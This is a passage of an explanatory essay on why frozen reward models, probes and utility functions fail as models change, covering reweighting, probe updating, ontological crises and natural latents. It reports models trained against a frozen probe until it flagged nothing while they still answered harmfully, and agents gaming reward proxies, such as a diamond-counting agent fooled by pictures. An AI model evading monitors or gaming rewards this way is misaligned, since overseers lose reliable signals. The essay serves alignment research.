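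The early policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model learns from comparisons of them that longer is better. Training then lengthens the answers until they all exceed 200 words. The best simple rule for these answers is "shorter is better", but even a million more comparisons of short answers would only confirm the old rule. The reward model therefore keeps rewarding the policy for longer answers when it should favor shorter ones.

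Ackermann and colleagues show that after the first policy update, the standard method is inconsistent in the statistical sense: its estimate doesn't approach the right value as the data grow. The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to match human preferences everywhere. A model that could represent the 200-word rule exactly would eventually learn it from the early policy's answers, because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

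One remedy is to ask people to compare the new policy's answers, which costs time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the new policy would be likelier to produce. For a pair of answers a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)],

where π(a) is the probability that a policy gives answer a. The developer knows both policies, so this needs no new labels.

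For example, suppose 10% of the old policy's answers are long and 70% of the new policy's are, while the mix of answers within each length stays the same. A long answer then contributes a factor of 7 and a short one a factor of 1/3.

| Pair | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both long | 1% | 49 | 49% |
| One long, one short | 18% | 2.33 | 42% |
| Both short | 81% | 0.11 | 9% |

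The last column matches the pairs the new policy would produce, as it should. But with 1,000 comparisons, ten pairs now carry almost half the weight, so a few careless judgements could determine what the reward model learns. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and one of its terms shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping that term constant as the largest weight rises from 1 to 49 would take about 2,400 (49²) times as many comparisons.

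Retraining the reward model after every update would have been too slow, so they retrained it after every 100,000 training samples. At each stage, they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the first. A gold reward model again replaced human judges, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Model and task | Standard method | With correction, three stages |
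|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method did better in every row, although only the first is an average over several runs. It is less clear whether the corrected reward model caused the improvement. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, the standard method won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

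The weights were also very mild. To stop a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 and made another adjustment to limit large values. A pair that had become a billion times likelier would then count at most about 2% more, so the corrected reward model is probably close to one retrained on the same data without weights. Stronger weights, with powers up to 0.03, showed no clear trend.

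The theory explains well why a frozen reward model can mislead a later policy. But the experiments suggest that, at least in this setting, the frozen model remained useful somewhat beyond the region where the usual penalty would have kept the policy. Weakening the penalty alone did not work as well, so moving in stages seems to matter.

### A frozen reward that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a frozen reward that held up while the policy changed. Their reward model has about 26 billion parameters and judges whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. It returns a probability p, which they adjust with two constants:

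reward = σ(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. They fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 to 1,024 labelled answers and then froze everything. These constants turn a raw probability of 0.80 into a reward of 0.71. The labelled answers came from four other language models, so the reward had no labels from the policy it was about to train.

That policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. It produced 25,600 answers over 100 updates, and the researchers checked each against the answer key but didn't use the results in training. A reward is calibrated if its scores match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are correct. To measure the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by score and found the gap between each band's average score and its share of correct answers. They then averaged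 the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

The calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary language-model judge built on the same network and calibrated the same way. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so there was no sign of the policy learning to collect undeserved reward.

The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. Its answers also grew longer, which can be a symptom of over-optimisation, but answers from the policy trained on the answer key grew by the same amount.

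The calibration failed when the problems became harder. In a second experiment, the policy trained only on problems it had mostly got wrong. The average reward was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. Label shift could explain both results. About 36% of the answers used for calibration were correct. The policy did much better than that in the main experiment, where the reward was slightly too low, and worse on the hard problems, where the reward was too high.

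The effect of a pure label shift is easy to calculate. If the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 17%, an answer that had a 50% chance of being correct now has a 27% chance. A small set of fresh labels is a partial remedy. The same frozen constants gave an error of 0.142 on computer code, and refitting them with 100 labelled answers to coding problems reduced it to 0.090.

A uniform error in the reward does less harm here than it would in a filter with a fixed threshold, where nothing cancels it. For each problem, the policy wrote eight answers, and training subtracted their average reward from each answer's reward. If every reward is 0.05 too low, so is the average, and the subtraction removes the error.

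This reward may have lasted longer than most because correctness in mathematics is more definite than human taste, and because the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy. Training was also short compared with that of Ackermann and colleagues, who trained their summarising policies on up to 300,000 samples. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each condition once, on mathematics only, and their company built the reward model. Their result shows that a frozen reward doesn't have to go stale as soon as the policy changes, but it doesn't rule out that the reward eventually will.

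### Training against a probe

Developers can also use a probe as a training signal, adjusting a model until the probe no longer detects something unwanted in its activations. This also involves selection, but the training changes the activations directly as well as the text. It therefore changes φ and the population of inputs together, unlike an ordinary model update, which is made without regard to the probe.

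*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen and updated probes in this role. The researchers started with two models that readily answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse they had removed. Training ran for up to 50 steps. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and training changed the model to lower the scores. A penalty discouraged changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

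The researchers kept the probe frozen in one condition and refitted it after every step in the other, using the same 1,500 labelled texts run through the latest version of the model. They also tried a more complex detector made of 16 non-linear probes. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 40 test requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Updated |
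|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, meaning that the probe no longer flagged anything the model wrote. Yet the models still gave harmful answers, and a developer who looked only at the probe would have concluded that training had succeeded. The more complex detector did not prevent this when frozen, and did slightly worse than the single probe on both models.

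Training against the frozen probe displaced the information, in the sense used for the boiler's sensors, but did not erase it. A new linear probe fitted afterwards had an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, almost the same as before training.

The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. At 90 degrees, the old and new probes measure unrelated directions, so the old probe's scores may carry no information about the distinction the new one detects. Tsatsos measured far smaller rotations after much heavier training, but that training had not used the probe's scores. Fitting a new probe after each step worked about as well as adjusting the existing one, so the benefit came from keeping the probe up to date with the model, regardless of the update method.

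Lower harmfulness did not always mean better behaviour. The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They, and Mistral in particular, often changed the subject, gave an answer with no usable content or produced broken text. When asked about a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a dish it called a "bomb". The probe had penalised harmful content but did not define a good answer.

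The results for honesty were more encouraging. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-14B, against updated probes for dishonesty, then tested whether it would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the detector, and the answers remained coherent. This experiment had no frozen probe for comparison, so it doesn't show how much updating the probes contributed.

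Updating the probe also solved only part of the problem. The 1,500 labelled texts stayed the same, so the new probes accounted for changes in how the model represented those texts but had no labels for the new kinds of text the model had begun to write. Ackermann and colleagues' reward model has the same limitation, because it learns only from old answers. In both cases, somebody would have to label some of the model's current output to find out whether the scores still track what people care about.

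## When an agent replaces its world model

When an agent replaces its world model, its utility function can lose its input entirely, because the new model may lack the states that the function scores. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to translate the old utilities into the new model. In most of the failures covered so far, the frozen component still received an input it could score, even if the score was wrong.

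### A goal written in terms of atoms

De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, the temperature of a gas depends on how fast its atoms move, so the designers can write the utility function as a calculation over a list of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not basic objects with definite positions and speeds. Its new model may not contain a list of atoms, in which case the utility function has no input.

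Physicists still use temperature in quantum physics, where they define it by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. Somebody who knew both theories could therefore rewrite the goal, but the frozen function can't, because it contains only the old calculation and no record of what it was for.

*Ontology identification*, an article on the reference site Arbital, describes the same problem in code. Suppose an agent's model stores each atom as an object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. To make the agent produce diamond, its designers write a utility function that counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. If the agent later adopts a model that lists only protons, neutrons and electrons, the count may be 0 for every plan, and the agent will have no reason to prefer any plan. If the new model uses the number 6 for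 something else, the function may count that instead.

The article adds that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered new physics. A utility function could therefore lose the states it is defined over through the same kind of routine update that makes a probe outdated.

### The corridor

De Blanc's method maps each state of the new model to states of the old one, then looks up the old states' utilities. In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

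| Square | Old model: left leads to, right leads to, sensor | New model: left leads to, right leads to, sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, left end | 1, 2, left end |
| 2 | 1, 3, neither | 1, 3, neither |
| 3 | 2, 4, neither | 2, 4, neither |
| 4 | 3, 4, right end | 3, 5, neither |
| 5 | – | 4, 5, right end |

De Blanc writes each model as a set of matrices with one column per square. In the old model, T₀ᴿ describes moving right, T₀ᴸ describes moving left, and A₀ describes what the sensor shows. T₁ᴿ, T₁ᴸ and A₁ are the corresponding matrices for the new model. For example, the second column of T₀ᴿ is (0, 0, 1, 0) because moving right from square 2 leads to square 3.

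The translation is a stochastic map, which de Blanc also calls φ. For each new square, it gives a probability distribution over the old squares. A computer search found the map below, and the last column shows the resulting utility.

| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
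| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new utility function, U∘φ, averages the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and the other squares have 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect. In the notation h(φ(x)), the old utility function is the frozen h, and the map is an extra step just before it. Duan's realignment of probes added the same kind of step.

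The middle square has no counterpart in the old model, so the map splits it about equally between old squares 2 and 3. This makes no difference to the original goal, because both old squares have a utility of 0, but it can affect other goals. If the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The agent would then prefer an equal chance of squares 3 and 5, with an expected utility of 2.25, to square 4 for certain, with a utility of 2. With evenly spaced utilities it would be indifferent.

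De Blanc mentions another answer, that the agent should stop one step short of the right end, but considers it less plausible. It would be correct if the designers had installed a charging point three steps from the left end and called it the right end because they also thought the corridor had four squares. Neither model contains that fact, so no map based on the two models could account for it.

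### How the search chooses a map

The search looks for φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, from old squares to new ones. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ doesn't have to be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict a move in the new model, one translates the current square into the old model, makes the move there and translates the result back. The search minimises the total error of such predictions:

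Σ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Each sum covers both actions a, left and right. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to measure how far a policy had moved. Here it is added up over the columns of the matrices, and it is 0 when the translated predictions match the model's own.

The sensor terms here differ from the printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ where A₀φ should be. The printed product is undefined, because A₀ produces probabilities for three sensor readings and φ⁻¹ needs probabilities for four squares. De Blanc's prose gives the right condition, that A₀φ should be close to A₁.

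For example, moving right from new square 2 actually leads to new square 3. The map translates new square 2 as old square 2, and moving right from there leads to old square 3. The search's φ⁻¹ then gives new square 3, the real outcome, a probability of 0.283 and new square 4 a probability of 0.715, so this move adds −ln 0.283, or 1.26, to the total. φ⁻¹ spreads its probabilities over several squares because sending old square 3 to new square 4 with certainty would give the real outcome a probability of 0 and make the error infinite.

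Translating a new square into the old model and back loses some information. The end squares come back as themselves, but the middle square does so only 27.6% of the time and otherwise nearly always comes back as one of its neighbours. De Blanc describes the result as close to an identity matrix, which would leave every square unchanged, but that description doesn't fit the middle square well.

The choice of divergence also affects the result. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper used this asymmetric measure. Another thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about choosing an ontology were open.

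De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt. The program started from random maps and made small improvements until none helped, and it got stuck at several solutions. The map above is the best of ten runs, and an agent that used a worse one could have had a different goal. The method also requires a finite number of states and is too slow for large models.

A more basic limit is that both models must have the same sensor readings and actions, because the method has no other way to connect them. It therefore can't handle the boiler's change from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The search also returns its best map even when the two models have little in common, and de Blanc gives no conditions under which a good map must exist.

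### Agents that never leave their first model

An ontological crisis can occur only if an agent replaces its ontology, and some agents are designed never to do so. Suppose the designers choose one set of possible worlds and define both the agent's prior (its initial probabilities) and its utility function on that set. New evidence changes the probabilities, but the possible worlds stay the same, so the utility function always applies.

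If the truth is not among those worlds, the agent may become confused. Suppose an agent can consider only four-square corridors but allows for moves that sometimes fail. In the real corridor, every trip from the left end to the right takes four moves instead of three. The agent could conclude that a quarter of its moves fail. It would then expect 42% of trips to take only three moves, but none would. It would still reach the right end, because it would keep moving right until the sensor showed the end.

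An agent with a richer set of possible worlds can describe the true world in its old terms. The corridor agent might suppose that one square has a sticky floor, which always uses up exactly one move. Its predictions would then be perfect, although it would count two real squares as one.

*Ontology identification* gives a more worrying example, an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. This agent considers only worlds made of classical atoms, and its utility is the amount of diamond. When it observes quantum effects, the simplest explanation available to it is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. Its utility function still applies, but it now counts diamonds in the world outside the supposed computer and ignores real diamonds, which the agent takes to be part of the simulation. The article doesn't predict what the agent would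 do, but there is little reason to expect it to make diamonds.

This objection holds for agents whose designers define a prior and a utility function on the same fixed set of worlds. It also holds for an agent that permanently keeps one coarse model and accepts a more detailed model only if that model comes with a map to the coarse one. De Blanc makes a similar practical proposal, in which a programmer chooses a family of models in advance and a program translates the utility function into all of them before the agent starts running.

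The objection doesn't cover an agent whose utility function reads particular features of a neural network world model that developers retrain. Each update can change what those features represent. Even where the objection holds, it shows only that the utility function keeps returning a number. AIXI-atomic's utility function always returns a number, but that number no longer tracks the diamonds its designers wanted.

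### Utility defined on percepts

Another way to avoid a crisis is to define utility in terms of the agent's percepts, the signals it receives, which stay the same when its theories change. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. As *Quantum AIXI* (2025) explains, AIXI chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment in a very broad class of computer programs and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, with each extra bit halving the initial weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

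If AIXI discovers quantum physics, weight moves from programs that predict classical observations to programs that predict quantum ones. The utility function needs no translation because it only adds up rewards. AIXI can't be computed in practice, but designers could also define a simpler agent's utility on its percepts.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. The agent may also manipulate whatever produces the signal. *Ontology identification* makes the same point about an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds, which could put pictures in front of its webcam without making any diamonds.

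The boiler rule is already defined on percepts, and after the sensor changed, it was still well defined but no longer protective. Defining utility on percepts therefore solves the problem of missing states, but it gives up any guarantee about what the percepts indicate.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide range of utility functions on the whole history of actions and percepts. A designer could use this to define utility as the output of a fixed program that estimates the amount of diamond from camera images. That program would be a frozen classifier, and the agent would select its inputs, much as a policy selects the inputs to a frozen reward model during training.

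Their extension also exposes a gap in the definition. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a finite time, so a designer has to decide what value to give an unfinished history. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With reward weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 2/3.

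This calculation values everything after the end at 0. If all the rewards were negative, 0 would be the best possible result, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents. They know of no strong argument for treating a program that stops as a prediction of death, so they also develop a version that treats the stop as ignorance about what comes next.

### The pointers problem

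De Blanc's agent translates its own goal from one of its models to another, but an AI system that is supposed to help people has to translate between their model of the world and its own. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this is difficult because people mostly value latent variables, which they infer but don't observe directly. For example, people want even strangers they will never meet to be happy.

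Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but none of its pictures shows this, so the person ranks it as high as a similar world without a genocide. In another world, the pictures include a news report about mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The system may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. It has learned how the person estimates a world's value from pictures, but the person cares about what is actually happening there.

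*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback using a model of what the evaluator believed when giving it. In the genocide example, the system would treat the high ranking as a judgement about a peaceful world, because the person thought the pictures showed one.

But such a model still has to connect the person's beliefs to something real. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. A system with an accurate model will have no variable for the ghosts' happiness, so the utility function will be missing an input. Wentworth concludes that we need a way to tell which latent variables correspond to something in the world, and to what.

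Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that the ghost example needs more detail to show a problem. If there are no ghosts, nobody needs to make them happy. And if the person's beliefs already determine how they would react to learning this, a system that understood those beliefs could work out the reaction. The problem is harder if the person's whole morality, including their reasons for being honest and hard-working, depends on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If they stopped believing in the ghosts, they might stay honest, stop caring about honesty, or keep some values and drop others. If they don't trust their own first reaction, the system can't work out what to do just by predicting it.

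Demski's other example is depression. People usually talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system with this more detailed model might have no variable called "depression". It shouldn't respond by convincing people they are cured, and it would treat them less effectively if it went back to the simpler model.

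Wentworth, like de Blanc, looks for a correspondence between two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case a system should recognise this instead of using the best one available. Demski would instead ask whether, according to people's own beliefs, the system's estimates track what they care about. For example, a patient may reasonably think that a psychiatrist can judge their depression better than they can, even without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. This seems a better test than similarity between models, but it depends on people being able to recognise expertise, so a system that was good at seeming expert could pass it.

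### When several translations fit

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a goal has more than one reasonable translation into an agent's new world model. In one example, every object in a factory is either a smooth red cube or a furry blue egg, and a robot gets a reward for each red cube it sorts correctly. Its first model records only colour. A more detailed model also records shape and texture, so the reward could now be for red objects, for cubes or for smooth objects. All three translations give the same rewards for the objects the robot has seen so far, but only the first gives a reward for a furry red egg.

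The same description fits the corridor. With four squares, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same place, but with five they are different places. De Blanc's search returns a single map and doesn't flag this difference. Armstrong's approach would have the agent detect it, then act cautiously or ask for help. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a later podcast interview, describes the aim as having an agent's goals change along with its world model, since goals that keep their old definitions could go badly wrong.

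The main difficulty is deciding which translations are reasonable. The rule "Count every red object except this one" also agrees with the old reward on everything the robot saw before that object arrived. If such rules counted, almost any new object would cause splintering. Armstrong therefore considers only natural translations, roughly those with a simple definition in terms of the old reward and the new features. But simplicity depends on the choice of features, and Armstrong's definition doesn't specify how to measure simplicity or how much disagreement to allow.

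*Ontology identification* notes that asking for help can also fail, because the agent's instructions have to define the people it should ask. If they define programmers as objects made of carbon atoms, the agent may be unable to find any programmers in a world model based on quantum fields.

### Rescuing a utility function

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a default rule in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. If something we value turns out to consist of simpler parts, we should value those parts, in the right arrangement, as we valued the whole. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide warmth was an illusion and stop caring about it, or accept that warmth has always been this motion. Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction, which means people who preferred a warm summer to a cold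 winter will still prefer it.

The rule is easy to apply to ordinary heat, because particle motion explains nearly everything people associate with it, including why ice melts. It would be harder to apply if people had also counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as valuable warmth. That sensation has a different physical basis, so they would have to decide whether to value both or only one.

Once the diamond-making agent's model includes neutrons, the agent can distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds. Its old utility function treated all carbon alike because its old model didn't represent the difference. *Ontology identification* argues that whether carbon-14 counts is partly a question of what to value, so better physics alone can't answer it.

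Rescuing can also mean giving up a theory to keep the value behind it. Imagine people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that caloric made warmth good. If they learned that caloric doesn't exist, Yudkowsky thinks they would usually find it more appealing to go back to their original feelings about warmth and connect those to particle motion than to look for the most similar thing that does exist, such as electricity. De Blanc's method has no such step, because it starts from the old utility function and has no access to the reasons for it.

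Yudkowsky admits that logic doesn't require a rescue. Someone who stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent as someone who learned to value particle motion. The argument for rescuing is meant for people who are still undecided and feel, on reflection, that it would be strange to stop caring about everything that turned out to have parts.

That appeal has less force for an artificial agent. People have feelings about warmth that predate any theory of heat, and they can check a proposed translation against those feelings. The temperature-controlling agent has only a formula about atoms. Unless its designers also supply their reasons for wanting the temperature controlled, or examples of rooms they would consider warm enough, it has nothing to check a translation against when the formula stops working.

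## Which concepts can be carried from one model to another

Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they gave up classical physics, although the agent that made the same change lost its list of atoms. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one model must also be recoverable from another, even if the two models otherwise have little in common. If a frozen component's input is such a concept, engineers can reconnect the component after the model changes, but they still have to find the connection.

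### Two models of one coin

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models give every combination of observations the same probability, but may explain them with different latent variables, A for Alice and B for Bob. Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B, so that anyone who knows B can work out A, but she doesn't know which variable Bob uses.

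The answer depends on two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable, so someone who knows the variable learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines the variable, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. They assume that Alice's variable A and Bob's variable B both satisfy mediation, meaning that each fully explains the connection between the observations. Alice can then be certain that A is a function of B, whatever B is, if and only if A also satisfies redundancy.

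Suppose a mint makes coins that land heads either 30% or 70% of the time, give or take 0.1 percentage points. Someone flips one of these coins 1,000 times in the morning (X₁) and 1,000 times in the afternoon (X₂). Alice's variable is the coin's bias rounded to the nearest 10%. Either run is enough to determine it, because a 30% coin will practically never land heads more than 500 times in 1,000. Given the rounded bias, the morning run contains only about two millionths of a bit of information about the afternoon run. The rounded bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

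Bob's variable is the number, from 1 to 6, of the machine that made the coin, and he doesn't think about bias. Machines 1 to 3 make the 30% coins and machines 4 to 6 make the others, so Alice's variable is a function of Bob's.

Suppose Alice's variable also includes the result of the first flip of the morning. It still satisfies mediation, but the afternoon run doesn't reveal that flip. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, knowing the machine number still leaves a 30% chance that the flip was tails. Alice could recover her variable if Bob's happened to include a record of the morning's flips, but that isn't guaranteed.

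### Why the theorem holds

Redundancy is enough to make Alice's variable a function of Bob's because it forces each machine to correspond to a single rounded bias. Suppose instead that machine 2 made both kinds of coin, 90% with a rounded bias of 30% and 10% with a rounded bias of 70%. Bob's variable satisfies mediation, so the two runs are independent given the machine, and they would indicate different biases in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Redundancy rules this out because it requires the runs to agree every time.

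In this argument, only Alice's variable has to be redundant, and only Bob's has to mediate. For a frozen component, this means the old input has to be redundant and the new model has to explain the connection between the observations.

Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use the entire morning run as his variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, since someone who already knows the morning run can't learn more about it from the afternoon run. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of the morning run, and since Bob could equally use the afternoon run, her variable must be a function of that too. Weaker conditions might be enough if Alice knew more about how Bob's model worked.

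The theorem also has an approximate version:

H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, for someone who knows B. The first error, ε_med, is the information the two observations still share once B is known. The second, ε_red, is the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing only one observation, using whichever observation leaves more.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case where the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's variable is the median of the first 1,000 flips, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. A second run of 1,000 flips nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair, so ε_red is only 0.058 bits. Bob's variable is the exact bias, for which ε_med is 0. Bob's uncertainty about the median is therefore at most about 0.12 bits.

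Low uncertainty of this kind means that some rule gives the right answer with high probability, because a standard inequality limits the error rate of the best guess to half the uncertainty in bits, which is 6% here. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post, had left this question open.

However, we can learn little about rare dangers from such an average. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the initial uncertainty about whether a request is harmful is only 0.011 bits, so a limit of 0.12 bits would hold even if the new model contained no information about harm.

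### Reconnecting a frozen component

Suppose a frozen component h reads Alice's variable A, and its owners replace Alice's model with Bob's. If the theorem applies exactly, some function f recovers A from Bob's variable B, so h(f(B)) gives the same verdicts as h(A). The change of model can therefore displace the component's input, in the sense used for the boiler's sensors, but can't erase it.

The owners still have to install f. Two natural latents over the same pair of observations are functions of each other, but their values may have different names, as with the boiler's readings in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

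Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large region gives nearly the same temperature, and widely separated regions are nearly independent given that temperature. De Blanc's agent would therefore have been easier to repair if its utility function had taken temperature as input instead of a list of atoms.

Some variables have to become coarser before they meet the redundancy condition. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples at about the same temperature. Each observation reveals only which side of that point the temperature is on. The post argues that a coarser variable of this kind exists whenever a looser, noisy version of the conditions holds. One step in its proof was invalid, but a new proof followed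 a year later. A component that needed only the coarser variable could survive a change of model, while one that read the exact temperature might not.

### When the new model predicts something different

The theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions only about the two chosen observations. World models are usually replaced because the new one predicts better, so the old and new models will differ on some predictions, but they may still agree on these. For example, classical and quantum physics disagree about a great deal but give nearly the same predictions for thermometers in a warm room.

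Small disagreements are also tolerable. If Alice's and Bob's probabilities differ by at most one percentage point for every event, then the two runs give different rounded biases at most one percentage point more often in Bob's model than in Alice's.

Larger disagreements can make the concept itself ambiguous. Suppose Bob discovers that someone sometimes swaps the coin at lunchtime. The morning and afternoon runs can then indicate different biases, so "the coin's bias" could refer to either coin. Armstrong's robot had the same problem with "red cube" when it encountered a furry red egg.

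Two neural networks can make nearly identical predictions and still have very different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that turn each input x into a vector f(x) and each possible answer y into a vector g(y). The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many language models and classifiers have this form.

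If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors vary in enough directions, a single invertible matrix converts one model's f(x) into the other's. This supports using a matrix to realign a probe's input. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result doesn't extend to models that agree only approximately, as measured by KL divergence.

The proof by Nielsen and colleagues uses models that put nearly all the probability on the right answer. The input vectors form clusters, one for each answer. A second model can arrange the clusters and their answer vectors differently and still give the right answer nearly all the probability. The divergence between the two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily small, even though no matrix comes close to converting one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between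 the representations of some image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

The two theorems are compatible. In the rearranged model, one can still tell which answer an input belongs to. A component that reads only the answer can therefore keep working, but a component that relies on which clusters are close together may not.

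### Whether safety targets meet the conditions

Dangerously hot water is a good candidate for a natural latent. Two thermometers in different parts of the boiler and a pressure gauge would each reveal it. Any new model that explained why these instruments agree would have to contain the information the boiler rule needs.

It is harder to divide a conversation into two observations that both reveal a harmful request. Suppose someone chats about gardening for an hour and asks in one message how to make a poison. If the observations are the first and second halves of the conversation, only one reveals the request. An engineer could instead use the request and the model's answer. Both often reveal the subject, though a short refusal might not. Other targets, such as a crack that appears in only one photograph of a weld, may not be redundant under any useful division.

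Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents don't always exist. With two observations, X₁ and X₂, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observations are independent given that shared value. Grouping the data differently can produce a better approximate latent. For a die of unknown bias, two groups of 500 rolls work much better than 1,000 separate rolls, because a single roll gives little information about the bias.

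Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't provide a way to find f. Bob's variable could be encrypted, for instance, and in a neural network f could depend on thousands of activations in a complicated way. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Redundancy at least suggests a way to look for f. Since A is a function of the observations, the owners can compute A and B from the same stored observations and fit a function to the pairs, much as Duan did to realign activations. The theorem gives them reason to expect that a suitable function exists, but they still have to test whether the fitted one works on new cases.

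### Do separately trained networks converge?

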